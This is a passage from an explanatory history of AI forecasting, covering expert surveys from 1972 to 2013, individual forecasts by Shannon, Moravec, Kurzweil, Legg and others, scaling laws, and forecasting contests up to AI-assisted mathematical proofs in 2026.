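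A fuller account would most benefit researchers outside the English-speaking world. Haigh admits that English-language histories present AI as almost entirely British and American. He cites South Korea, where AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, just as the American boom was collapsing. Nilsson named Bryson, Ho and Werbos, who had all worked at American universities, as earlier discoverers of backpropagation, but left out Linnainmaa. He did mention Fukushima's layered vision network as a forerunner of the hierarchical models. Haigh writes that LeCun invented convolutional networks, although Fukushima had published their basic layout in 1979.

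Accounts that omit Ivakhnenko, Fukushima, Amari and the Lugano group make the persistence of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio with neural networks look like rare foresight. A fuller account suggests that people in several countries pursued the approach for their own reasons, most of them without predicting that it would take over AI.

### Recent historical work

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than forty works on the history of machine learning. They found that practitioners had written most of the accessible ones, often from their own memories and with a bias towards events they had taken part in. They put Nilsson's and Sejnowski's histories in this group. Historians and sociologists tended to be more critical, but they usually wrote for one another and said little about the technical work. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog found only one work in this second group from before 2012, Olazaran's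 1996 paper on the perceptron controversy.

They are machine-learning practitioners who want their colleagues to learn historical methods and make room for professional historians. They regard long literature surveys as usually the most reliable way to assign credit, and consider Schmidhuber's the most prominent. But such surveys give little context. Schmidhuber's 2022 history covers more than five hundred references in under thirty pages, which leaves little room to explain why people at the time ignored most of them.

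Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog also warn against treating the history of machine learning as part of the history of AI. They cite Aaron Plasek's argument that historians who focused on AI had neglected the building of large labelled data sets. A reader of those histories before 2012 would have found little about the kind of work Li was doing with ImageNet.

For *perceptron*, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) used Frank Rosenblatt's papers in the Library of Congress and interviewed people who had known him in the 1960s. Much of the book consists of poems made from old documents, but it also reprints some of Rosenblatt's own words. His 1960 reply to a question about the perceptron was much more cautious than the predictions in the newspapers. He said that whether there was a better way of learning than the human one was an empirical question he could not yet answer.

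Dobson and Mosteirin found that Rosenblatt had left little of his own voice in the archives, which makes other people's memories of him more valuable. If historians wait a hundred years, as Sejnowski suggested, they will have no witnesses to ask. Eugene Endres, one of the people they interviewed, died not long afterwards, in October 2022.

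## What surveys and individual forecasters predicted before deep learning was accepted

Surveys and dated forecasts are better evidence of what researchers expected from AI than textbooks and histories, which mostly record what researchers thought it had already achieved. In most surveys from 1972 to 2013, respondents predicted when machines would match human intelligence but not how, so their answers give little idea of whether they expected neural networks to succeed. When organisers did ask about methods, respondents thought neural networks worth pursuing but did not single them out. Some individual forecasters came closer, usually by getting either the method or the date right.

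### Michie's poll of 1972

The earliest known survey appears in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), an article by Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh. The 67 respondents, British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, estimated in 1972 how many years would pass before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level".

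Michie gave the results only as a graph, and later versions of the numbers disagree. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for more than 50, which adds to only 62%. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) uses a table from 1973 and gives 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. The second set is more plausible. If 60 people answered, 19 would be 32% and 25 would be 42%, so Müller and Bostrom probably printed numbers of people as percentages.

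The middle answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this was a longer wait than respondents predicted in almost any later survey. It was also far more cautious than the best-known forecasts of the period. The statistician I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. People who publish predictions tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, so famous quotations are a poor guide to what the field believed.

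The poll's closest question to one about method was how long it would take for studies of the brain to contribute to machine intelligence. In his own article, Michie called "inductive generalization", the forming of general rules from examples, the most interesting capability and the one researchers understood least. Deep learning eventually made great progress on this problem. But the programs Michie reviewed mostly used stored knowledge to search through possibilities, and he thought progress depended on finding better ways to represent that knowledge. He also warned that nobody had an objective basis for forecasting.

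In the same year, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked experts when various imaginary AI products would exist as prototypes and when they would go on sale (*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, 1973). Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005, so there is no comparable record of opinion from the 1980s revival or the slump that followed.

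### The Dartmouth vote of 2006

In a multiple-choice poll at the Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, the organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would be able "to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 votes, 50 (41%) went to more than 50 years, another 50 to never, and 23 (19%) to dates within 50 years.

Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from the organisers and published three of the questions. Another question asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought with a machine. This time 51 of 110 voters (46%) chose a date within 50 years. The gap suggests that many voters objected more to the phrase "every other aspect" than to the idea of a thinking machine. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) cautions that some voters may have taken the phrase to include consciousness,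 and that many of them were probably students.

Two of the three published questions treated understanding the brain as the way to build a thinking machine, but deep learning succeeded without that understanding. Hinton's colleague Osindero described deep networks to the same audience, but the published votes didn't measure whether his listeners expected much from them.

### The small polls of 2009 and 2011

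*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at a March 2009 conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, human-like abilities rather than programs for single tasks. Seventeen of them were active in AI research. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

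Unusually, this survey also asked what kind of software the first such machines would use. The options were neural networks, probability theory, logic with uncertainty, simulated evolution, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, or a design that combined several of these. No single technique had strong support from more than a few people, although probability theory did best. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the full write-up of the survey, reports that a majority favored a combination. The breakthrough of 2012 came instead from AlexNet, a single neural network that learned everything from pixels to labels and beat systems assembled from separately designed parts.

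Goertzel and his co-authors also asked what would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Most respondents thought it would bring the dates forward by only a few years. Many believed progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and some feared the money would do harm. AlexNet, which a student trained on two gaming cards, fit the view that a few capable people mattered more than money, but the language models that followed needed enormous spending on computers.

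One respondent said that a program might pass a third-grade exam through "advances in natural language processing" without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. This remark has held up better than the totals, since language models later did very well on written exams while still making mistakes that few children would make.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) collected 35 answers at an Oxford conference in January 2011. It defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific work. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

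They also asked how closely the first such machine would resemble the human brain. Eight people expected a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of an actual brain. Twelve expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected something completely artificial. Random answers would have split about the same way. It is still hard to say who was right. The units of a neural network are loosely based on nerve cells, but its designers do not copy the brain's wiring, and the brain probably does not use backpropagation in its standard form.

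When Sandberg and Bostrom asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was less than five years away, many respondents named an artificial mouse, rat, dog or monkey. They seem to have expected machines to match increasingly intelligent animals before learning human language. But programs could write fluent essays before anybody had built a convincing artificial monkey.

The blogger Alexander Kruel asked researchers and other thinkers similar questions in 2011 and 2012. Twenty of them gave complete answers about when machines would be as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts gives their medians as 2025, 2035 and 2070.

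### Müller and Bostrom's question about approaches

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the largest survey to ask about methods before most of the field had accepted deep learning. They invited 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 answered:

| Group | Answers | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 88 |
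| Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012 | 72 | 111 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 250 |
| The 100 most cited living AI researchers | 29 | 100 |

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Their first question was which research approaches "might contribute the most" to it. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 boxes as they liked. These are some of the results:

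| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms discovered by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large data sets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |
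| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

Neural networks came fourth and got nearly twice as many ticks as logic-based systems, the option closest to traditional symbolic AI. At least in this sample, people did not regard them as a dead end. But a tick meant only that the respondent thought the approach might be among the main contributors. The percentages for all 17 options add up to about 473%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. About 14 more people ticked cognitive science than neural networks, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

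The options also mixed a field of study (cognitive science), a technique (neural networks) and resources that almost any technique can use (hardware and data). AlexNet combined three of the options: neural networks, faster hardware and a large data set. Müller and Bostrom report each option separately, so their table does not show how many people ticked all three. If the choices had been independent, about 5% of respondents, or nine people, would have done so. The real number could well be higher, since somebody who believed in one of the three had a reason to believe in the others.

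The list had no box for machine learning in general, so a researcher who expected learning from data to prevail, but had no view on which technique would do it, could not say so. One anonymous respondent complained about this in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of participants' replies. The wording of the options could also change the result a lot. Only 2.6% ticked "Bayesian nets", although Pearl had just won the Turing Award for them and probability theory had been the most popular single technique in the small 2009 poll.

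About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", which is hard to reconcile with only two saying that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 10%. Some of the 30 may have skipped the question about dates or ticked the box as a protest. Müller and Bostrom put little weight on these answers. They had included the question partly to get people thinking before they chose dates, and they described the options as "an eclectic mix" of little significance.

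The sample was also unrepresentative of AI research. The first two groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers, and their members had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Whole brain emulation was especially popular in the AGI group, where 46% ticked it, while none of the most cited researchers did. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant difference between the groups on approaches, but with only 29 answers from the most cited researchers, they could have detected only a large one.

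The survey began about a month after the AlexNet workshop in Florence, so it does not strictly show what people thought before the result. By the time the most cited researchers received their invitations in May 2013, Google had bought Hinton's company. Many respondents outside computer vision probably had not heard of either event or did not see why it mattered for machines with general abilities.

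Expectations in the comments varied widely. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, thought that big data, growing processing power and AI techniques were together speeding up the field. The roboticist Fabio Bonsignorio wrote that current approaches had "hit critical bottlenecks" and that robotics was moving towards the reverse engineering of animal intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised symbolic AI since the 1960s, refused to take part, telling Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's early criticism largely correct. But it was aimed at programs built from explicit rules, and it did not help him recognise that a different approach had started to work.

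The median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The most cited researchers were a little more cautious, giving a 50% chance by 2050. People who ticked a particular approach did not give noticeably earlier or later dates than others. If many of those who ticked neural networks had thought a breakthrough was under way, they would probably have given earlier dates.

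### What the surveys had in common

| Survey | Answers | Even chance of human-level AI | Question about method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | About 60 | 2022 (median estimate) | Only about the contribution of brain studies |
| 2006, Dartmouth vote | 123 | More than 50 years away (median vote) | None among the published questions on software |
| 2009, Goertzel and colleagues | 21 | 2040 (conversation only) | Yes, eight options |
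| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | 2050 | Only about likeness to the brain |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 2040 | Yes, 17 options |

The organisers defined human-level AI differently each time, so the predicted dates are only roughly comparable. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* also notes that many participants in several of the surveys worked on AGI or thought about it a lot, and they may have been more optimistic than ordinary AI researchers.

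Nobody asked whether neural networks would overtake hand-designed methods on a particular task by a particular year, though that question would have tested foresight best. The ImageNet contest would have made such a forecast easy to check.

### Claude Shannon on brain-like machines

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made one of the best early forecasts about neural networks, which Muehlhauser quotes at length. Shannon divided AI into a logical approach, an approach based on rules of thumb, and a "neurological" approach that simulated nerve cells. He called the neurological approach important, "with a long-range future", but did not expect spectacular results within ten or twenty years without a breakthrough in understanding the nervous system.

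He was right about the delay, since backpropagation did not become widely known until 1986. He also had good reasons to expect it, because simulated networks of the time had at most a few thousand nerve cells while the brain had billions, and nobody knew how to connect that many units even if they could build them. But he was wrong about what would end the delay, which was a training method, faster computers and more data, with little help from neurophysiology.

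Two years earlier Shannon had told a panel that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single part would have an easily described job and groups of parts would work together. This is a good description of how a deep network stores what it has learned. Shannon expected people to find such a machine very hard to design. He did not suggest that training could produce most of the design automatically, although Rosenblatt was already working on that idea.

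### Moravec and Kurzweil on computing power

For the years 1971 to 1992, Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts by individuals of when human-level AI would arrive. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men made their forecasts by extrapolating the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the brain's.

Moravec set out the calculation most clearly in a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 million instructions per second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied:

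1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million

Moravec estimated that a computer as powerful as the brain would carry out 100 trillion instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. Gaming cards reached roughly this speed early in the decade, so his hardware forecast was very good.

He was also right that AI tends to improve when researchers get faster machines, an unfashionable view when most of them were looking for better algorithms. His main omission was the computation needed for training. Training AlexNet took over 300 million times as much arithmetic as using it to recognise one picture, because training went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times, with a backward as well as a forward pass each time. A computer just powerful enough to run a brain-sized network would take far too long to train one from scratch.

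The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and that a "singularity" would come in 2045, when machines would improve so fast that human life would change beyond recognition. He expected much of the software to come from scanning the brain and working out how it operates. The growth of computing power was a good guide to when AI would improve, and his date for conversation no longer looks far-fetched. But the programs that made that date plausible learned from text, and brain scans contributed almost nothing to them.

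In 2005, a reader who accepted Moravec's or Kurzweil's argument had good reason to expect powerful AI in the 2020s, but could not have used the argument to choose which research group to fund.

### Shane Legg's forecasts

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had a better record on both counts. In December 2009 he predicted human-level AI between about 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. A blog post from that month, *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009), summarises the forecast.

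At the end of 2011 Legg restated it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. The most likely year, or mode, was 2025 and the average, or mean, was 2028. For any such curve, the median (the point with equal chances on either side) follows from the other two:

median³ = mean² × mode

Counting from the start of 2012, the mean of Legg's forecast was 16 years away and the mode 13, so the median was about 15 years away (the cube root of 16 × 16 × 13). Legg was in effect giving even odds of human-level AI by about 2027.

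Legg has hardly changed his forecast since. In a later interview, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, defining it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also do things such as devise new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. In his early forecasts he said only "roughly human level", so it is unclear which of the two he meant.

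Legg's dates were more accurate than his reasoning. He assumed in 2009 that computers capable of 10¹⁸ calculations per second would be commonplace by 2020, but none in the official ranking of supercomputers reached that speed until 2022. He also expected discoveries about the brain to contribute more to the design of AI than they did.

In the 2011 post, Legg predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all of them "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed". He was right that these skills would be learned, which was the most important feature of the method. By the end of 2019 neural networks had learned each skill separately, although no leading system combined them all. Legg wrote the post ten months before the AlexNet result, when most vision researchers still designed their features by hand.

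### Hinton and Schmidhuber on method

Hinton was right about neural networks for decades. But his 1992 argument, that research would eventually converge on evolution's methods, would have been just as good in 1970 or 2010, so nobody could have used it to predict when neural networks would succeed.

Hinton was also only partly right about the details. In a 2007 lecture at Google, he described a network that passed pictures of handwritten digits through a narrow middle layer and learned to reconstruct them. It learned mostly without labels, needing them only for a last step. He expected this kind of learning to be central. AlexNet did not use it, though the idea later returned in a different form in language models.

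At the AGI conference in March 2009, Schmidhuber projected a singularity in 2040, five years before Kurzweil's date, according to The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009). He had explained the date in a 2007 article, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He estimated that each gap between the most important events in human history was about half as long as the one before. If the first gap in such a series is 100 years, all the later gaps together add up to another 100, so the series has to end at a definite time.

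The choice of events largely determines the result, and people remember more events from the recent past than from the distant past. Schmidhuber himself asked whether the pattern came from the way people remember history. If his date turns out to be right, little of the credit should go to his argument.

His judgement about methods was better. In the same article he pointed to rapid progress on programs that learn to process sequences, where his group's neural networks were among the leaders. Such networks later became important in speech recognition and translation. But he also had high hopes for problem-solvers that are mathematically optimal in theory, which have had much less practical effect.

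### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and early AI safety

People who worried early about the dangers of advanced AI did not generally expect it to come from neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a 2008 essay, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. He said he drew no particular conclusion from this, but he objected that people still presented an old idea as revolutionary.

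The essay is therefore a weaker example of a failed prediction than it may seem. Yudkowsky did not say that neural networks could never work, and he gave examples of ones that did. He failed to see how soon they would become important, but so did nearly everyone else following the subject in 2008, when the networks' best-known successes were still in reading digits.

Yudkowsky also preferred designs that people could analyse mathematically, because he thought it would be extremely hard to make a powerful system safe if nobody understood how it worked. This reasoning has held up much better than his view of neural networks' prospects. In a 2023 talk he described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers", and researchers still understand only a small part of what large networks do.

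His institute, MIRI, listed several other ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. The FAQ discusses projects that try to approximate AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would need more computing power than all the matter in the universe could provide. It also mentions whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of human thinking, and direct connections between brains and computers. None of these has come close to producing superhuman general intelligence.

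Bostrom considered a similar range of possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book for which he and Müller had carried out their survey. They were artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations of people. He thought AI was the most likely to lead to superintelligence first, which looks right so far, but he did not single out deep learning as the way to build it. The book came out nearly two years after AlexNet, when most of computer vision had already switched to deep learning.

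Bostrom could leave open how advanced AI would be built because his main argument did not depend on it. He argued that a very capable machine could be dangerous if its goals differed from those of its makers, so the argument still applied after deep learning arrived. But it gave readers in 2014 little help in deciding which existing systems to study, and the people who expected AI to have a clean mathematical design had little reason to run experiments on neural networks.

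## Whether forecasts improved after 2012

By 2016 almost every leading machine-learning researcher had accepted deep learning, so forecasters could focus on how far it would go instead of which method would win. They asked more precise questions than before and gained a new tool, the scaling law, for predicting how much a model's error will fall as the model grows. Even so, most badly underestimated progress on exams and in mathematics, and the dates forecast for advances in cars, robots and hospitals tended to be too early.

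### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. In 1993 Corinna Cortes, Jackel, Vapnik and two colleagues at Bell Labs trained learning machines on small samples, fitted such a formula to the errors, and used it to predict the error with all the data. This spared them weeks of training on poor designs. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several learning methods on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Accuracy was still rising at a billion words.

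In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found the same pattern in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. As they enlarged the training sets, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Better network designs lowered the line but hardly changed its slope.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the pattern to model size and computation. They studied language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. As long as a model had enough text to learn from, its error followed this formula:

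L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and L is the average error in predicting the next word or word fragment. An error of L is equivalent to narrowing the prediction down to e^L equally likely choices, where e is about 2.718.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, for which the formula gives an L of about 2.30, or ten choices. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, which gives about 1.60, or five choices. Making the model more than a hundred times larger should therefore halve the number of choices. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies L by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so L falls by the same proportion each time, but each step adds ten times as many parameters as the last.

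The general form of the scaling law held up, but its details needed correcting. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its 70-billion-parameter model, trained on more than four times as much text, beat an older model four times its size.

A more serious limitation for forecasters is that the formula predicts a model's error but not its skills. Increasing a model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters lowers L by about 18%. Nobody could have predicted from the curve that the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 would get two-digit additions right only about half the time, while the full version would get nearly all of them right.

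### Who bet on scaling

OpenAI, whose chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had helped build AlexNet, made the boldest early bet on scaling with GPT-3, which was far larger than any model Kaplan's group had tested. Kaplan and several of his co-authors, including Dario Amodei, then left to found Anthropic, which also bet on scaling.

Many people who accepted deep learning still doubted how far current methods could go. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. Three months later, a Google language model solved half the problems in a mathematics test that earlier models had nearly always failed. LeCun said in 2023 that large language models were an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI, because he thought machines needed to learn how the physical world behaves. His view is harder to judge, since language models have done best at text, code and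 mathematics, and he was mainly talking about other abilities.

The 2020 formula also covers only one source of later progress. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, lists three more in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026): training models by trial and error with rewards, letting them work longer on each problem, and adding software that lets them act as agents. A forecaster with a perfect scaling law in 2020 would still have had to guess that these methods would work.

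### The 2016 survey of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of 352 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. Together, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061.

Forecasts in the 2016 survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, respondents said 122 years, much later than their forecast for machines that could do every task better than people. The two answers are inconsistent, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The team later repeated the survey several times. The forecast for every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, when it was 2060, but in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's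 release, it was 2047.

Experts surveyed in 2016 already knew that computing power, and not only ideas, drove progress in AI. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent thought that progress over the previous decade would have been 50% smaller if the cost of computing had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold. The median answer was the same for halving the progress in algorithms. Only about 60 people answered each question.

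The survey respondents' median forecast was that a Go program would beat the best players in about 2034 after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey began, but that didn't make the forecast wrong. According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games and Lee about 50,000, so respondents were predicting when a program could win after training on about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo.

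Other answers are easier to check. Respondents expected a program to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and chatbots could do it by 2023. They expected a program to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the top human score was 90. Respondents gave 2059 for research mathematics, though that question required a machine to think of the theorems as well as prove them.

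Forecasters were too optimistic about robots. Their median forecast was that robots would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by early 2022, and assemble any LEGO set by late 2024. No robot could do either by those dates.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict how AI systems would score on particular tests at particular dates. The tests included MATH, which consists of competition problems for school students, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

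When the forecasts were made, the best model solved about 7% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasts, so the forecasters had been overconfident as well as underestimating progress. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted".

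The forecasters Steinhardt paid predicted that AI would score 52% on the MATH benchmark by 2025, which surprised him because he had expected a lower score. A Google model came within two points of their figure three years early.

Forecasters did overestimate progress on one of the contest's tests, which involved recognising pictures that someone had slightly altered to fool a network. They expected 70.4% accuracy by June 2022, but the best result was 66.6%. Researchers were putting far less effort into that problem than into the others, and making models larger helped less.

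Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to the median. In a follow-up post, *AI forecasting two years in*, he found that other AI experts had also done fairly well. People who followed the field closely had learned from the surprise, at least for a short time.

### The tournament of 2022

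The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions to be settled.

Superforecasters and AI experts predicted when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across this question and three tests of language models, including MATH and MMLU, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

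The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology does not explain these misses. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but it removed 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Most questions had nothing to do with AI, and many concerned rare events that did not happen, which favored both rules. The scores therefore don't show that extending the trend would have predicted the Olympiad result.

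### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute next set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. In August and September 2025 the institute asked the panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each in 2000, and six were still unsolved.

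The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute's write-up, also summarises the forecasters' reasons. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, within "a year or year and a half". It turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These forecasters also argued that mathematics suits AI because a program can check an answer. Those with low forecasts replied that an Olympiad problem takes an afternoon and uses known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take an entire career. Several thought that AI would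 need entirely new designs.

Some of the low numbers may reflect the prize rules more than doubts about AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several panelists thought this made 2027 almost impossible regardless of what AI could do.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI agents would be able to complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

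The experts' number almost exactly matches a doubling every seven months, the rate METR originally measured. They may have extended that older trend or reached the number some other way. Todd says he made this kind of mistake in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. He often forecast a pace between the two trends, and the faster one continued.

Todd made another mistake with percentages. When progress is exponential, a test score that has risen from 2% to 4% will next reach 8%, not the 6% people naturally expect. FrontierMath, a set of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days, shows how large this error can be. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a new OpenAI model scored 24% by the end of 2024, which already passed one survey's median forecast for the end of 2025. As a member of the institute's panel, Todd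 predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most. The score had reached 94% by September.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known geometry problem. In September the company solved Navier–Stokes, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. That month AI also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes a mathematician calling the implications "staggering".

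On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

Hardly anyone had forecast this. Todd reports that more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. He later estimated a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered, and the question required an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

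A differently worded question did better. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance in answer to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). They had to predict only whether AI would solve the next problem before a person did, not when.

Forecasters remained cautious even after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The forecast date on Metaculus moved from the 2040s in July to about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus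 users do not update their forecasts, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date.

Hassabis came closest, naming the right problem and missing the date by about two months, though a rival company solved it. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who in July 2025 predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Some people then overcorrected. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the odds on a betting market rose from 5% to better than even that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

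### Forecasts that were too early

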